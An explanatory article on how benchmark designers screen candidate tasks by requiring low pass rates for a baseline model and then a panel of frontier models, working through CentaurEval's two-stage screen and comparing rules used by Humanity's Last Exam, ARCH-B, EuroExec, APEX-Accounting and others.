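# Two-stage screening of benchmark tasks: low pass rates for a baseline model, then for a panel of frontier models

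## Why do benchmark designers keep only tasks that models fail?

A benchmark is a set of tasks, each with a grading rule, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Many designers accept a task into a new benchmark only if current models mostly fail it. In two-stage screening, a designer tests one chosen model on each candidate task, then tests several of the strongest available models on the remaining tasks. The designer keeps a task only if every model fails it nearly every time.

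Benchmark designers keep only tasks that models fail so that there is headroom to measure later models. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, point out that a benchmark is of little use for measuring the next generation if current models solve nearly every task on the day it is released. They add that a low pass rate is a design goal but doesn't guarantee a good task, since models also fail broken tasks.

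### Templates, instances and pass rates

Designers often screen templates, which are task patterns with blanks, instead of single tasks. Filling in the blanks produces an instance, a concrete task that a model can attempt. Suppose a template reads: "A [business] keeps its bookings in a file of [number] rows, some of them entered twice. Write a function called [name] that returns the amount each customer owes, counting every booking once." One instance might use a dental clinic, 400 rows and the name balance_due, and another a boat-hire firm, 9,000 rows and the name totals. Both require a function that finds the duplicates and then adds up what each customer owes. A grading program runs the function on data that the model has not seen and records a pass or a fail.

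If a model attempts 20 instances of a template and solves 3, its observed pass rate is 15%. Its true pass rate is the share it would solve of all the instances the template could generate, given the same tools, instructions and time limit. The designer can't run all of those instances, so they have to use the observed rate, which is a rough estimate after 20 attempts.

### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. The differences between those scores are then too small to rank the models by.

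For the closeness of the scores they use an index. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, and compute exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. On a test of 400 questions, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93% give an index of about 0.93. If the fifth-best score is 80%, the index is about 0.11. (The standard error here is deliberately large: it treats 400 questions as if they were √400, or 20, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not look unsaturated merely because of their size.)

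Of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high. Age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks did so. The 14 benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the other 46. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to put substantive difficulty and regular refreshes ahead of surface variety. For example, changing a task's setting from a dental clinic to a boat-hire firm will not keep a benchmark useful if the underlying work is easy.

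Benchmark designers discard material that models have saturated. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, revised its composite index in October 2026, it replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions, with a refined 1,000-question version. It also removed the saturated questions from its own knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, and dropped three other benchmarks.

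On a valid test, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task, so it is not always a fault. The index is 1 whether five models all score 100% or all score 0%, because the models are tied in both cases. Akhtar and colleagues call a tie among top models stagnation when their scores are not near the ceiling. A benchmark that consists only of tasks every current model fails is stagnant from the start, and it cannot rank the models used in the screening. Designers accept this because they expect later models to solve some of the tasks and not others.

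### Three meanings of "trivially solvable"

Designers who want headroom try to keep out trivially solvable tasks, but people use that phrase for three different faults.

Designers most often consider a task too easy when an ordinary current model solves it at once. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) is a suite of healthcare tasks for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps using tools. Its designers discard a category of tasks as trivially solved if every agent they evaluated passes every task in it. This rule is lenient, because one failure by any agent is enough to keep the whole category.

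A task can also be trivial because it has a shortcut, a way to pass without the ability the designer wanted to test. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options per question, where blind guessing yields 10%. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images from six benchmarks of visual understanding, and four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The team also trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10%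 on average.

The remaining fault is in the grader, which may accept an empty submission. τ-bench tests agents on customer requests, and some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the grader counted an empty response to an impossible request as a success. An agent built on GPT-4o, which did try to help the customers, passed 35%.

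Screening by pass rate directly removes only tasks that current models find easy. It catches a shortcut only if one of the screening models happens to take it, which raises the pass rate and removes the template. Otherwise, the template enters the benchmark with the shortcut still available. The screen is even less reliable at catching tasks that an empty submission would pass, because capable models rarely submit nothing. The τ-bench figures imply that doing nothing succeeded on at least some tasks where the GPT-4o agent failed, so a screen based on that agent would have counted those tasks as hard.

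The direct check is an empty run, in which the designer submits nothing and confirms that the grader rejects it. Models always fail a task that nobody could pass, so such a task meets any upper limit on the pass rate. To catch these tasks, the designer does a reference run, which executes the author's own solution and confirms that the grader accepts it.

### What the two stages are for

In the baseline test, the designer generates several instances from each template and runs one chosen model on them. If the model solves more than a small permitted number, the designer revises or drops the template. This removes easy tasks cheaply. If the baseline model solves 60 of 100 candidate templates, a panel of strong models has only 40 left to attempt. This can save considerable money because agents are expensive to run. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues counted 28,801 trials and $105,933 of agent spending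 in the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal.

The cross-model test then runs the surviving templates on each model in the panel, and again nearly all attempts must fail. This guards against model-specific weaknesses, which are causes of failure peculiar to one model or model family. For instance, the baseline model might fail a template because it misreads one date format or gives up early on long files, but the same template could be easy for every other model. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) call the baseline test a fidelity test and the cross-model test a generalization test.

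### Earlier filters

Screening against models began as a way to remove accidental clues from datasets. For *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built 113,000 multiple-choice questions about how a video caption continues. The right ending was usually the real next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. They worried about annotation artifacts, which are small regularities in length or word choice that let a program pick the right answer without understanding the sentence.

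Their remedy was adversarial filtering. They generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption and trained a group of small classifiers, designed to pick up little besides style, on part of the data. They ran the classifiers on the rest and replaced the wrong endings that were easy to spot with ones the classifiers mistook for real. They repeated this until the classifiers did little better than chance, and crowd workers then checked the questions. Humans answered 88% correctly, while models at the time scored under 60%.

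BERT, a more powerful language model released the same year, soon reached 86% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how in *HellaSwag*. BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, so the endings evidently contained clues that the earlier classifiers had been too weak to detect. Zellers and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with BERT as the filter and a better generator for the wrong endings. Humans scored 95.6% on the new version and BERT 47.3%. An older model that had scored 59% on SWAG fell to 33.3%, so filtering against one model had made the questions hard for others as well. The researchers concluded that benchmarks would have to keep changing along with the models.

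Later results on HellaSwag support them. Six years after the benchmark's release, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the answer options alone, and the model scored 87%. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset that other researchers had selected to reduce this kind of problem. Filtering removes the clues that the models used in the filter can find, but a later model may find others.

Retraining a large model in every round was also costly. *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of commonsense problems, introduced a lighter procedure called AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, went on to analyse and test on several datasets. AFLite uses a fine-tuned model once, to turn every item into a list of numbers. After that it repeats a cheap loop:

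- Split the items at random many times, each time training a simple classifier on one part and testing it on the other.
- Give each item a predictability score, the share of those predictions that were right.
- Delete the most predictable items, provided that their scores reach a set threshold.

The loop ends when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size. In SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After filtering, the best model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62%, while human performance stayed high.

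*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used people as the adversary. Each writer saw a passage and a target label and wrote a sentence that the model would misjudge, with up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people checked the labels so that a writer's mistake would not count as a hard question. BERT, the model that first-round writers had to fool, scored 0% on that round's test set by construction. RoBERTa, a stronger model trained on the same data, scored 47.6%, where chance is 33%, so some of those questions were hard mainly for BERT. In later rounds, writers faced a model drawn at random from several, which kept them from exploiting the faults of any single model. The cross-model test has much the same purpose. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found signs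 that both filtering and human writing disadvantage the screening model in particular.

### From trained classifiers to general models and agents

All of these projects screened with models that researchers had first trained on the same kind of question. Many current designers use general models without that extra training. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, put 2,200 candidate questions to four such models. It sent human reviewers the 1,013 questions that at most two models answered correctly, including 147 that all four missed. The designers thought a question that all four missed might be hard, ambiguous or invalid, and left the reviewers to decide which.

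Under the older method, if a classifier trained on a dataset cannot predict its answers, the dataset probably contains few clues of the kind that classifier can learn. Under the newer one, if a general model fails a task, that is some evidence that the model cannot do the task, which is closer to what a benchmark designer wants to know. But the older method is better at finding shortcuts, because training a model on a dataset amounts to a search for them and prompting it does not. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with the MMLU-Pro options and no question, it scored 23%, against 41% after training. A screen that only prompts its models will probably miss some shortcuts that training would uncover.

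Agent tasks add a further difficulty because they have more parts. A multiple-choice item is little more than a question, some options and a label, while an agent task includes instructions, files, software dependencies, tools, a computing environment, a reference solution and a grading program. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues stress that a failure can arise in any of these. For *HealthAgentBench*, designers therefore read transcripts of agents' attempts before admitting a task. They send a task back to be fixed if it has a shortcut, such as a grading script the agent can open, or more than one reasonable answer.

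## How does a two-stage screen work, step by step?

The CentaurEval paper, which introduces a benchmark of programming tasks, gives a formula for its two-stage screen and pass rates for both stages, so it is a convenient example to work through. Luo and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. An earlier version of the paper used the name HAI-Eval for the benchmark.

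Luo and colleagues wanted tasks that take a person and an AI system working together. By their definition, an AI agent working alone should almost never solve such a task, and people should score higher on it with AI help than without. The two-stage screen checks only whether agents fail alone, so they tested the effect of AI help in a separate study with human participants.

The benchmark has 45 templates, covering three levels of difficulty and three jobs: software developer, machine-learning engineer and data scientist. Each template has a fairly basic algorithm at its core. The designers add things that make real projects confusing, such as vague requirements, diagrams that contain some of the rules, and old code with little documentation. They also add tedious work, such as parsing data files, to give people a reason to use the AI.

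### From template to instance

An agent built on GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, turns the templates into instances. It works with four tools:

- A technical tool sets the numbers that affect the logic, such as the amount of data and the performance required. It follows fixed rules and stays within ranges that the designers calibrated beforehand.
- An implementation tool picks software versions and settings from an approved list.
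- A context tool writes the setting, such as the company, the user's role and the industry.
- An interface tool chooses the names of functions and variables.

The agent sets the numbers, checks them for conflicts, and then writes a realistic scenario around them. In one published example, the template allowed a network of 10 to 30 nodes, and the technical tool returned 23 nodes, 42 connections and a budget of 7 upgrades. The finished instance is a folder with a task description, starter code and the settings for the computing environment. The agent also writes a grading script with matching numbers and names.

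Only the technical and implementation tools are supposed to affect an instance's difficulty. But the agent also writes some ambiguity into the scenario, so that the solver has to work out what the client wants. Two instances with the same numbers might therefore differ in difficulty, and Luo and colleagues relied on human reviewers to catch this.

### The two limits

Let P(A, t) be 1 if agent A solves instance t in one attempt and 0 if it fails. Luo and colleagues accept a template only if it meets both of these conditions:

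- Baseline test: the average of P(A, t) for the baseline model over 20 instances is at most 0.05.
- Cross-model test: the average of P(A, t) over 10 instances is at most 0.10 for every model in the panel.

A template stays in only if the baseline model solves at most 1 of 20 instances and each panel model solves at most 1 of 10. The designers don't average the panel models' results, so if one model solves 2 of its 10 instances, the template is rejected even if the other solves none. The panel's limit is proportionally twice as high as the baseline's, but with 10 instances the only stricter limit would be no passes at all.

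Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic, was the baseline model. Luo and colleagues chose it because it was widely used and their human participants would also be working with it. The panel consisted of GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers wanted each of the three leading providers' latest and most capable model that worked in the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. GPT-4.1 attempted tasks that it had worded itself, which could have given it an advantage, but it solved none of them.

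One attempt can include up to 25 automatic retries. A control program gives Copilot the task description, Copilot writes code, and the program runs a set of visible tests and returns the results so that Copilot can correct its work. The attempt ends when the code passes all the visible tests or the time runs out. The grading script runs the hidden tests only after that.

To pass, the code must satisfy every hidden test, including tests of speed and memory use. The system sets the speed and memory limits before each evaluation by running two reference solutions, one efficient and one inefficient.

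### One template through both stages

One published example, a hard-level task for data scientists, is about a company's customer transactions. The solver's program receives a list of amounts, a window length k and a number x. For every run of k consecutive transactions, it must find the x most frequent amounts and add up all their occurrences. If two amounts are equally frequent, the larger one takes priority. If a window has fewer than x different amounts, the program adds up everything in it. The task description calls the result the "Prime Impact Aggregate", an invented business name.

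Suppose the amounts are 5, 5, 8, 8, 3, 3, 3, with k = 6 and x = 2. The first window holds 5, 5, 8, 8, 3, 3. Each amount appears twice, so the program keeps the two larger ones and returns 5 + 5 + 8 + 8 = 26. The second window holds 5, 8, 8, 3, 3, 3. Here 3 appears three times and 8 twice, so the program returns 3 + 3 + 3 + 8 + 8 = 25.

The obvious program recounts everything for each window. This works, but with 100,000 transactions and a window of 50,000 it reads about 2.5 billion values. Only one amount leaves and one enters when the window moves, so a faster program updates its counts and ranking for just those two amounts. The grading script compares the submitted answers with those of a simple brute-force program, then times the submission on a large dataset, where it must be much faster than the obvious program.

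In the baseline test, Claude Sonnet 4 attempts 20 instances of this template. If it solves two or more, the template is rejected. Otherwise, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attempt 10 instances, and the template passes only if neither model solves more than one.

Luo and colleagues report the results of the screen only for all 45 templates together. This template probably had no passes, since 42 of the 45 had none. When they later ran five models on the finished benchmark, none of the models solved any hard instance on a single unaided attempt.

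### The results of the screen

The published results are percentages. Since there were 45 templates, with 20 instances each for the baseline model and 10 for each panel model, it is easy to recover the counts:

| Model | Stage | Attempts | Passes | Observed pass rate | Templates with no passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Baseline test | 900 | 3 | 0.33% | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | Cross-model test | 450 | 0 | 0% | 45 |
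| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cross-model test | 450 | 1 | 0.22% | 44 |

Claude Sonnet 4 passed once on each of three templates, which put each exactly at the limit of 1 in 20. No model passed on the other 42, so Gemini's single pass was on one of these three.

The final templates are therefore mostly well within the limits. The pass rate across the whole set is very low, at four passes in 1,800 attempts, but a template with 20 or even 40 failures and no passes could still have a true pass rate of several percent.

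### Expert review

To catch broken tasks, Luo and colleagues had two experts in software and AI review the templates separately from the screen.

The agent first generated 3 instances of a template. Both experts read all the materials and tried to implement each instance. If all 3 were sound, the agent generated another 7. The experts read all of these and implemented 2, picked at random. After any failure, the designers revised the template or the generating tools, and the review of that template started over.

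An instance had to be satisfactory in four respects:

- The requirements are clear and complete.
- The starter code runs, and the environment has everything it needs.
- The difficulty matches the template's level and stays the same across instances.
- The solver has to interpret requirements and can't succeed by recognising a familiar pattern.

The clarity criterion requires the description to specify the objective unambiguously, which is in some tension with the last criterion, that the solver must interpret "ambiguous or complex requirements". The two are compatible if the folder contains everything the solver needs but finding it takes work. Otherwise, a task could qualify as difficult because nobody could tell what its author wanted.

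The experts agreed closely on a sample of 90 instances, two from each template. Luo and colleagues reported Cohen's kappa values from 0.91 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But two reviewers can miss the same problems, so high agreement doesn't prove that they were right.

Of the 45 templates submitted for review, 40 passed the first time. Two needed revision after a failure among the first 3 instances, and one after a failure among the next 7. The designers rejected and replaced the other two. The experts therefore found faults in 1 in 9 of the templates that the designers had thought were ready.

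The review covered 10 instances of each template, but the baseline test used 20, so at least half of the baseline instances had not been reviewed. If any of those were broken, they would have counted as failures by the model.

### Can people solve the tasks?

For the human study, Luo and colleagues recruited 45 students and recent graduates who used AI coding tools regularly. Each person did two tasks alone and two with Copilot, with up to 60 minutes per task. This gave 90 attempts of each kind:

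| Level | Solved alone | Solved with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Medium | 4 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Hard | 2 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| All | 17 of 90 (18.89%) | 28 of 90 (31.11%) |

People can clearly solve at least some of these tasks, so a wholly broken benchmark can't be the only reason models fail. The study is much weaker evidence about any single template, because each had only about four human attempts (two alone and two with AI) and three-quarters of all attempts failed. The experts' own work is better evidence about individual templates, since they implemented 5 instances of each.

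Luo and colleagues describe the templates as intractable for people or models alone, but people working alone solved more than a third of the easy tasks, and AI help added only two successes there. The help made more difference on the hard tasks. They report that the overall gain, from 17 successes in 90 attempts to 28 in 90, is statistically significant. A simple comparison that treats every attempt as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the result may depend on how the analysis accounts for the same people having worked with and without AI.

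### What makes the tasks hard for models?

The rolling-window task has the same rules as a public exercise from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Doocs' *3321. Find X-Sum of All K-Long Subarrays II*, a copy of the exercise, has the same x most frequent values, tie-break and special case. Another copy, *3321. Find X-Sum of All K-Long Subarrays II* (2024), dates from 21 October, nine months before Luo and colleagues settled which models to evaluate. The models may well have seen the exercise and solutions to it in training. LeetCode gives an "Easy" rating to *Find X-Sum of All K-Long Subarrays I*, a version with small inputs, where speed hardly matters.

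Another such case is an example from CentaurEval's easy level for software developers, where the task is to count the numbers from 0 to n that read the same forwards and backwards in binary. LeetCode rates the same problem, *Count Binary Palindromic Numbers*, "Hard".

If the algorithms are familiar, much of the difficulty presumably lies in the wrapping. The designers intended this: they wanted difficulty to come from context and not from the algorithm. But they also say that the full text of the rolling-window task is "more verbose to make it hard for LLM parsing", and they make the same remark about the other two examples. (The published versions are short summaries.)

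Long descriptions are defensible because programmers often have to find a few requirements in pages of background, and the human participants had the same kind of documents to read. A model that can't find those requirements will be less useful at work, even if it knows the algorithm well.

Some long documents come from real projects, but designers lengthen others because current models read long text badly. Failure on a deliberately lengthened document shows that a 2025 model loses track of padded text, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks what Luo and colleagues call higher-order reasoning. The difficulty may also be short-lived, since a model that reads long text well would face only a familiar exercise.

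Another of their tasks has a more convincing obstacle. In this puzzle game, the player removes matching pairs from a grid and the remaining pieces fall. The description omits what happens when a column becomes empty. It refers the solver to an old prototype, whose code shows that the columns then move sideways but is far too slow to copy. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, imitated the prototype's slow search and missed the rule about columns. A participant then told it to ignore that method and remove pairs greedily, one after another. This was still too slow, so the model suggested re-checking only the rows and columns that had changed, and together they produced a solution that passed. The model had failed because it followed misleading code and overlooked a requirement, which are mistakes that matter in real projects.

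One could separate these kinds of difficulty by giving the same models both the short and the long description of each task. If they solved only the short version, the wording would be the obstacle. If they failed both, the obstacle would be something else, such as the speed requirement. None of the published results tables includes this comparison.

The speed requirement could explain some failures by itself. An attempt ends as soon as the code passes the visible tests. If those tests are small, a slow program can pass them and then fail the hidden tests, with no chance for the model to fix it. Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of about two minutes per easy task and five per hard task, while people with AI help took 23 and 47 minutes. The model also passed 19% of individual test cases but fully solved fewer than 1% of tasks. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that turning speed measurements into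 passes and failures makes the results harder to interpret, and they plan to report correctness and efficiency separately.

### Failures that have nothing to do with reasoning

Luo and colleagues ran the screen with no human intervention. They later ran the 450 instances of the finished benchmark both under the same conditions and with a researcher who repaired procedural failures. The researcher could correct a command that ran in the wrong software environment, install a library that the model had properly listed, give a script permission to run, change a port that was already in use, or set a missing environment variable. The researcher was not allowed to help with the logic.

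With these repairs, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 13 tasks instead of 3 (2.89%, up from 0.67%), Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 10 instead of 1, and GPT-4.1 passed 8 instead of 0. Most of the tasks that these models could solve had been counted as failures for procedural reasons. The models still failed at least 97% of the tasks, so procedural problems explain only a small part of the failures.

It could matter more for individual templates. If two of Gemini's ten passes were on the same template, that template would have exceeded the limit of 1 in 10 under the repaired conditions. The designers do not publish the passes by template, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

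Additional attempts had a similar effect. With ten attempts at each task and no repairs, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14 of the 450 tasks (3.11%) at least once. A template's pass rate depends on the model and the rest of the test set-up, including the coding tool and the number of attempts.

### Which models were missing?

The panel was small, and "the most capable model from each provider" meant the most capable one that Copilot offered. Luo and colleagues left out OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 because Copilot's agent mode did not support them. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, three months before the designers fixed their list of models on 26 July, and it released GPT-5 in August. The choice is defensible for a study of how people work with Copilot, but OpenAI's stronger models might have solved some of the templates that GPT-4.1 failed.

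Two models that weren't used in the screening, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, also attempted the finished benchmark. Neither solved any task in a single unaided attempt. This is mild evidence that the tasks are hard for more than just the screening models, but both come from companies that had a newer model in the screen, so they were unlikely to do better. The designers committed to evaluating new models every quarter until October 2026, which is a better test of whether the tasks stay hard.

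### Two things the designers leave out

Luo and colleagues do not say how many candidate templates failed the two-stage screen. They count only the two templates they rejected during expert review. The missing number matters because a larger pool contains more templates that pass by luck, and they could have tried 50 templates or 500 to get 45.

They also do not say whether the 450 instances in the finished benchmark were reused from screening. The numbers are consistent with reuse. The cross-model test used 10 instances of each template, as does the benchmark. GPT-4.1 solved 0 of 450 in both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1 of 450 in both. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 3 of 900 in the screen and 3 of 450 on the benchmark, as would happen if the benchmark contained half of the instances Claude was screened on, including the three it solved. But with pass rates this close to zero, separate sets of instances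 could easily produce the same counts.

If the benchmark used the same instances and runs as the screen, these three models' scores would just be the screen's results. Even with fresh instances, the designers had already removed every template on which one of these models did well. This selection also weakens their inference that the main obstacle is understanding the requirements, which they base on models doing almost as badly on easy tasks as on hard ones. Templates at every level had to meet the same limits on the pass rate, so scores would have been low at every level whatever the obstacle was.

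## What rules do other benchmarks use?

CentaurEval keeps a template only if every model fails it nearly every time. Most other benchmarks use looser rules. Some let a few models succeed, some average the results, and some also drop tasks nobody solves. Two sensible rules can therefore choose quite different tasks from the same pool.

A screening rule has five parts:

- which models attempt the tasks
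- how many attempts each model gets
- the limit on success
- how the designer combines the models' results
- what the designer drops when a result exceeds the limit: a single question, a template or a whole environment

### Every model must fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts, who were told to submit only questions that a panel of models had failed. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview attempted the text-only ones.

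About three-quarters of the questions require an exact answer, such as a number or a short phrase, and every model had to get these wrong. The rest are multiple choice with at least five options. One model was allowed to answer each of these correctly, because models sometimes guess right.

Allowing one model to be right makes a large difference. Suppose six models guess independently on a five-option question they know nothing about. The chance that all six miss is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, and the chance that at most one is right is 0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or about 66%. A rule that every model must fail would therefore discard about three-quarters of such questions, while the more lenient rule would discard about a third. With a panel of only four models, as for questions with images, the lenient rule would discard about 18%.

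Phan and colleagues describe the multiple-choice rule in two ways. Their appendix allows one model to succeed, but their main text requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. Suppose one of four models answers a five-option question correctly. The question passes the appendix's rule but fails the main text's, because the models average 25% and guessing would average 20%.

The filter recorded more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions were too hard for the models and went to human reviewers. The filter also gave writers feedback. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by adding options.

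### Some models may succeed

Each question in *ARCH-B* shows photographs or drawings of buildings, and the model must pick the correct one of four options, such as the photograph that matches a floor plan. The designers generated 200 candidates for each of 11 question types and kept those that at most two of four screening models answered correctly. The screening models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1.

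Of the 1,013 questions that qualified, 610 had been answered correctly by two models, so most of the pool was right at the limit. Human reviewers cut the pool to 354 questions, including 244 that two models had answered correctly.

A lenient limit makes sense for questions with four options. If all four models guess at random, about 95% of questions meet the limit of two correct answers, but only 32% would pass a rule that every model must fail. However, a lenient limit leaves less room for scores to improve. *ARCH-B* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 78% on the finished benchmark despite having been a screening model, and the best of the 25 models scored 84%. The weakest scored 10%, so the questions still separate models well.

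HeurekaBench has a still more lenient rule, under which the designers drop a question only if every screening model succeeds. It is a framework for testing AI "co-scientists", agents that analyse research data and draw conclusions from it. Its first benchmark covers single-cell biology. In one question, the agent has to use a dataset to find how the proportions of different cell states change after chemotherapy in patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer.

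In *HEUREKABENCH*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answer the candidate questions. To remove questions that a model can answer from memory without analysing the data, they dropped multiple-choice questions that both models got right and open-ended questions on which both scored above 3 on a 1-to-5 scale.

The rule seems too lenient for that purpose, since it keeps a question even if one of the two models answers it correctly. When Panigrahi and colleagues gave GPT-5 the multiple-choice questions without the data, it answered 35% correctly. On BaisBench, a similar benchmark whose questions came from a single model without validation, it answered 53% correctly. The filter may have helped, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways. Dropping a question if either model succeeded would have removed more of the questions that models can answer from memory.

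Other designers have also checked whether models could answer questions in unintended ways. MMMU-Pro (2024) is a harder version of MMMU, a test on expert material such as diagrams, maps and charts. According to *ARCH-B*, MMMU-Pro's designers removed questions that models could answer without the images, and added answer options. Phan and colleagues checked for answers that were easy to find online. If a model with web search answered a question correctly and a model without it did not, a person examined the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find.

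### Averages and rewriting

EuroExec screened its questions with one model and averaged that model's results. The benchmark has 413 questions about European business decisions, which 47 professionals wrote from cases they had worked on. For example, a decision about personnel in Germany might require the company to consult its works council. Each question has a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover.

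*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer each question and a Gemini Flash model grade the answers against the checklist. A question qualified if the answers covered at most 60% of the checklist on average over five passes. This rule limits average partial credit, so it can't be compared directly with a pass rate. For example, a question with scores of 90%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 30% would average 58% and qualify, even though one answer was nearly complete.

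If a question was too easy, its author rewrote the question, the checklist or both, and tried again. This took about 30 attempts on average. Authors could stop as soon as they got below the ceiling, which may explain why 176 of the 413 questions ended up between 50% and 60%.

Rewriting a question saves expert work that a simple filter would throw away. But an author can also get a question below the ceiling by making the checklist harder to guess, without making the decision harder. Arnal and colleagues had question authors write their own answers to 33 questions, and other experts judged 92% of the answers good enough. This is only weak reassurance, because the authors already knew what was on the checklists.

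BIG-Bench Extra Hard was also made by repeated rewriting. It replaces the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests on which the best models already scored over 90%. Each "task" is a family of similar questions, usually 200, so it is closer to a template than to a single question.

For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) made each task family harder, or replaced it, until two reference models from Google both scored below 70%. One was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-use model, and the other was an experimental Gemini Thinking model that specialised in reasoning. The researchers chose these models partly for their speed, which made it practical to test many versions.

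One of the old tasks was to work out whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" are true. Kazemi and colleagues first tried much longer expressions, but the reference model still did well. They found the reason by reading its answers, which showed that it was treating each expression as a line of Python code and evaluating it directly. In the final version, parts of the expression are statements in words or mathematics that the model must also judge true or false.

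The 70% limit applies to the family as a whole, so questions that both models can solve stay in. Even so, the best general-purpose model scored only 9.8% on the finished benchmark, and the best reasoning model scored 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which give great weight to a model's worst results. A model that scores 50% on one family and 5% on another has an ordinary average of 27.5% but a harmonic mean of about 9%.

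### Keeping the hardest environments

Tasks for agents often share an environment. In APEX-Accounting, each environment is a simulated company at the end of a month, with an accounting system, spreadsheets and other documents. The tasks include reconciling accounts and recording invoices. Experts wrote an average of 13.7 criteria for each task, and a model's score is the share that it meets.

The designers had 599 candidate tasks, but frontier models scored too high on them to leave much headroom. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, therefore kept only the hardest companies:

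1. They considered only companies with at least 16 approved tasks.
2. They scored the tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaging over three runs.
3. For each company, they took the average score on its 16 hardest tasks.
4. The ten companies with the lowest averages became the benchmark, with 16 tasks each. The next-lowest became a public practice set.

This rule has no fixed limit. It always yields ten companies, even from an easy pool, whereas a fixed limit might leave almost none. But the rule doesn't guarantee that any given task is hard.

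The rule can also discard very hard tasks. Suppose models score 45% on each of one company's 16 tasks, and at another company they score 10% on eight tasks and 90% on the other eight, for an average of 50%. The rule selects the first company over the second, which discards the second company's eight very hard tasks along with its easy ones.

On the finished benchmark, the best model met 56% of the criteria. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a full solution in any run, so models have plenty of room to improve. Partial scores still distinguish the models, which would be difficult with full passes alone.

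### Rules that also drop the hardest tasks

A task that every model fails would pass all the screens above. Some designers drop such tasks because they don't help compare current models.

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models answer correctly and how concisely they reason. It takes problems from existing tests of mathematics, programming and science, and keeps only those on which a varied set of models averaged between 10% and 90% accuracy. From these, it uses the 200 problems on which the length of the models' answers varied most. Problems that nearly every model fails would be of little use for measuring concision, because a short wrong answer is hardly better than a long one.

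With the same three screening models, this rule would reject every template in CentaurEval. CentaurEval limits pass rates to 5% for the baseline model and 10% for each of the other two, so the average can't exceed 8.3%.

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation is a method for placing models on a common scale of ability. Its designers note that saturation led others to replace older tests with harder versions such as MMLU-Pro (2024) and MMMU-Pro. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) argue that the most informative questions are those a model passes about half the time.

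They use the Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, on the same scale. The probability of a pass is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

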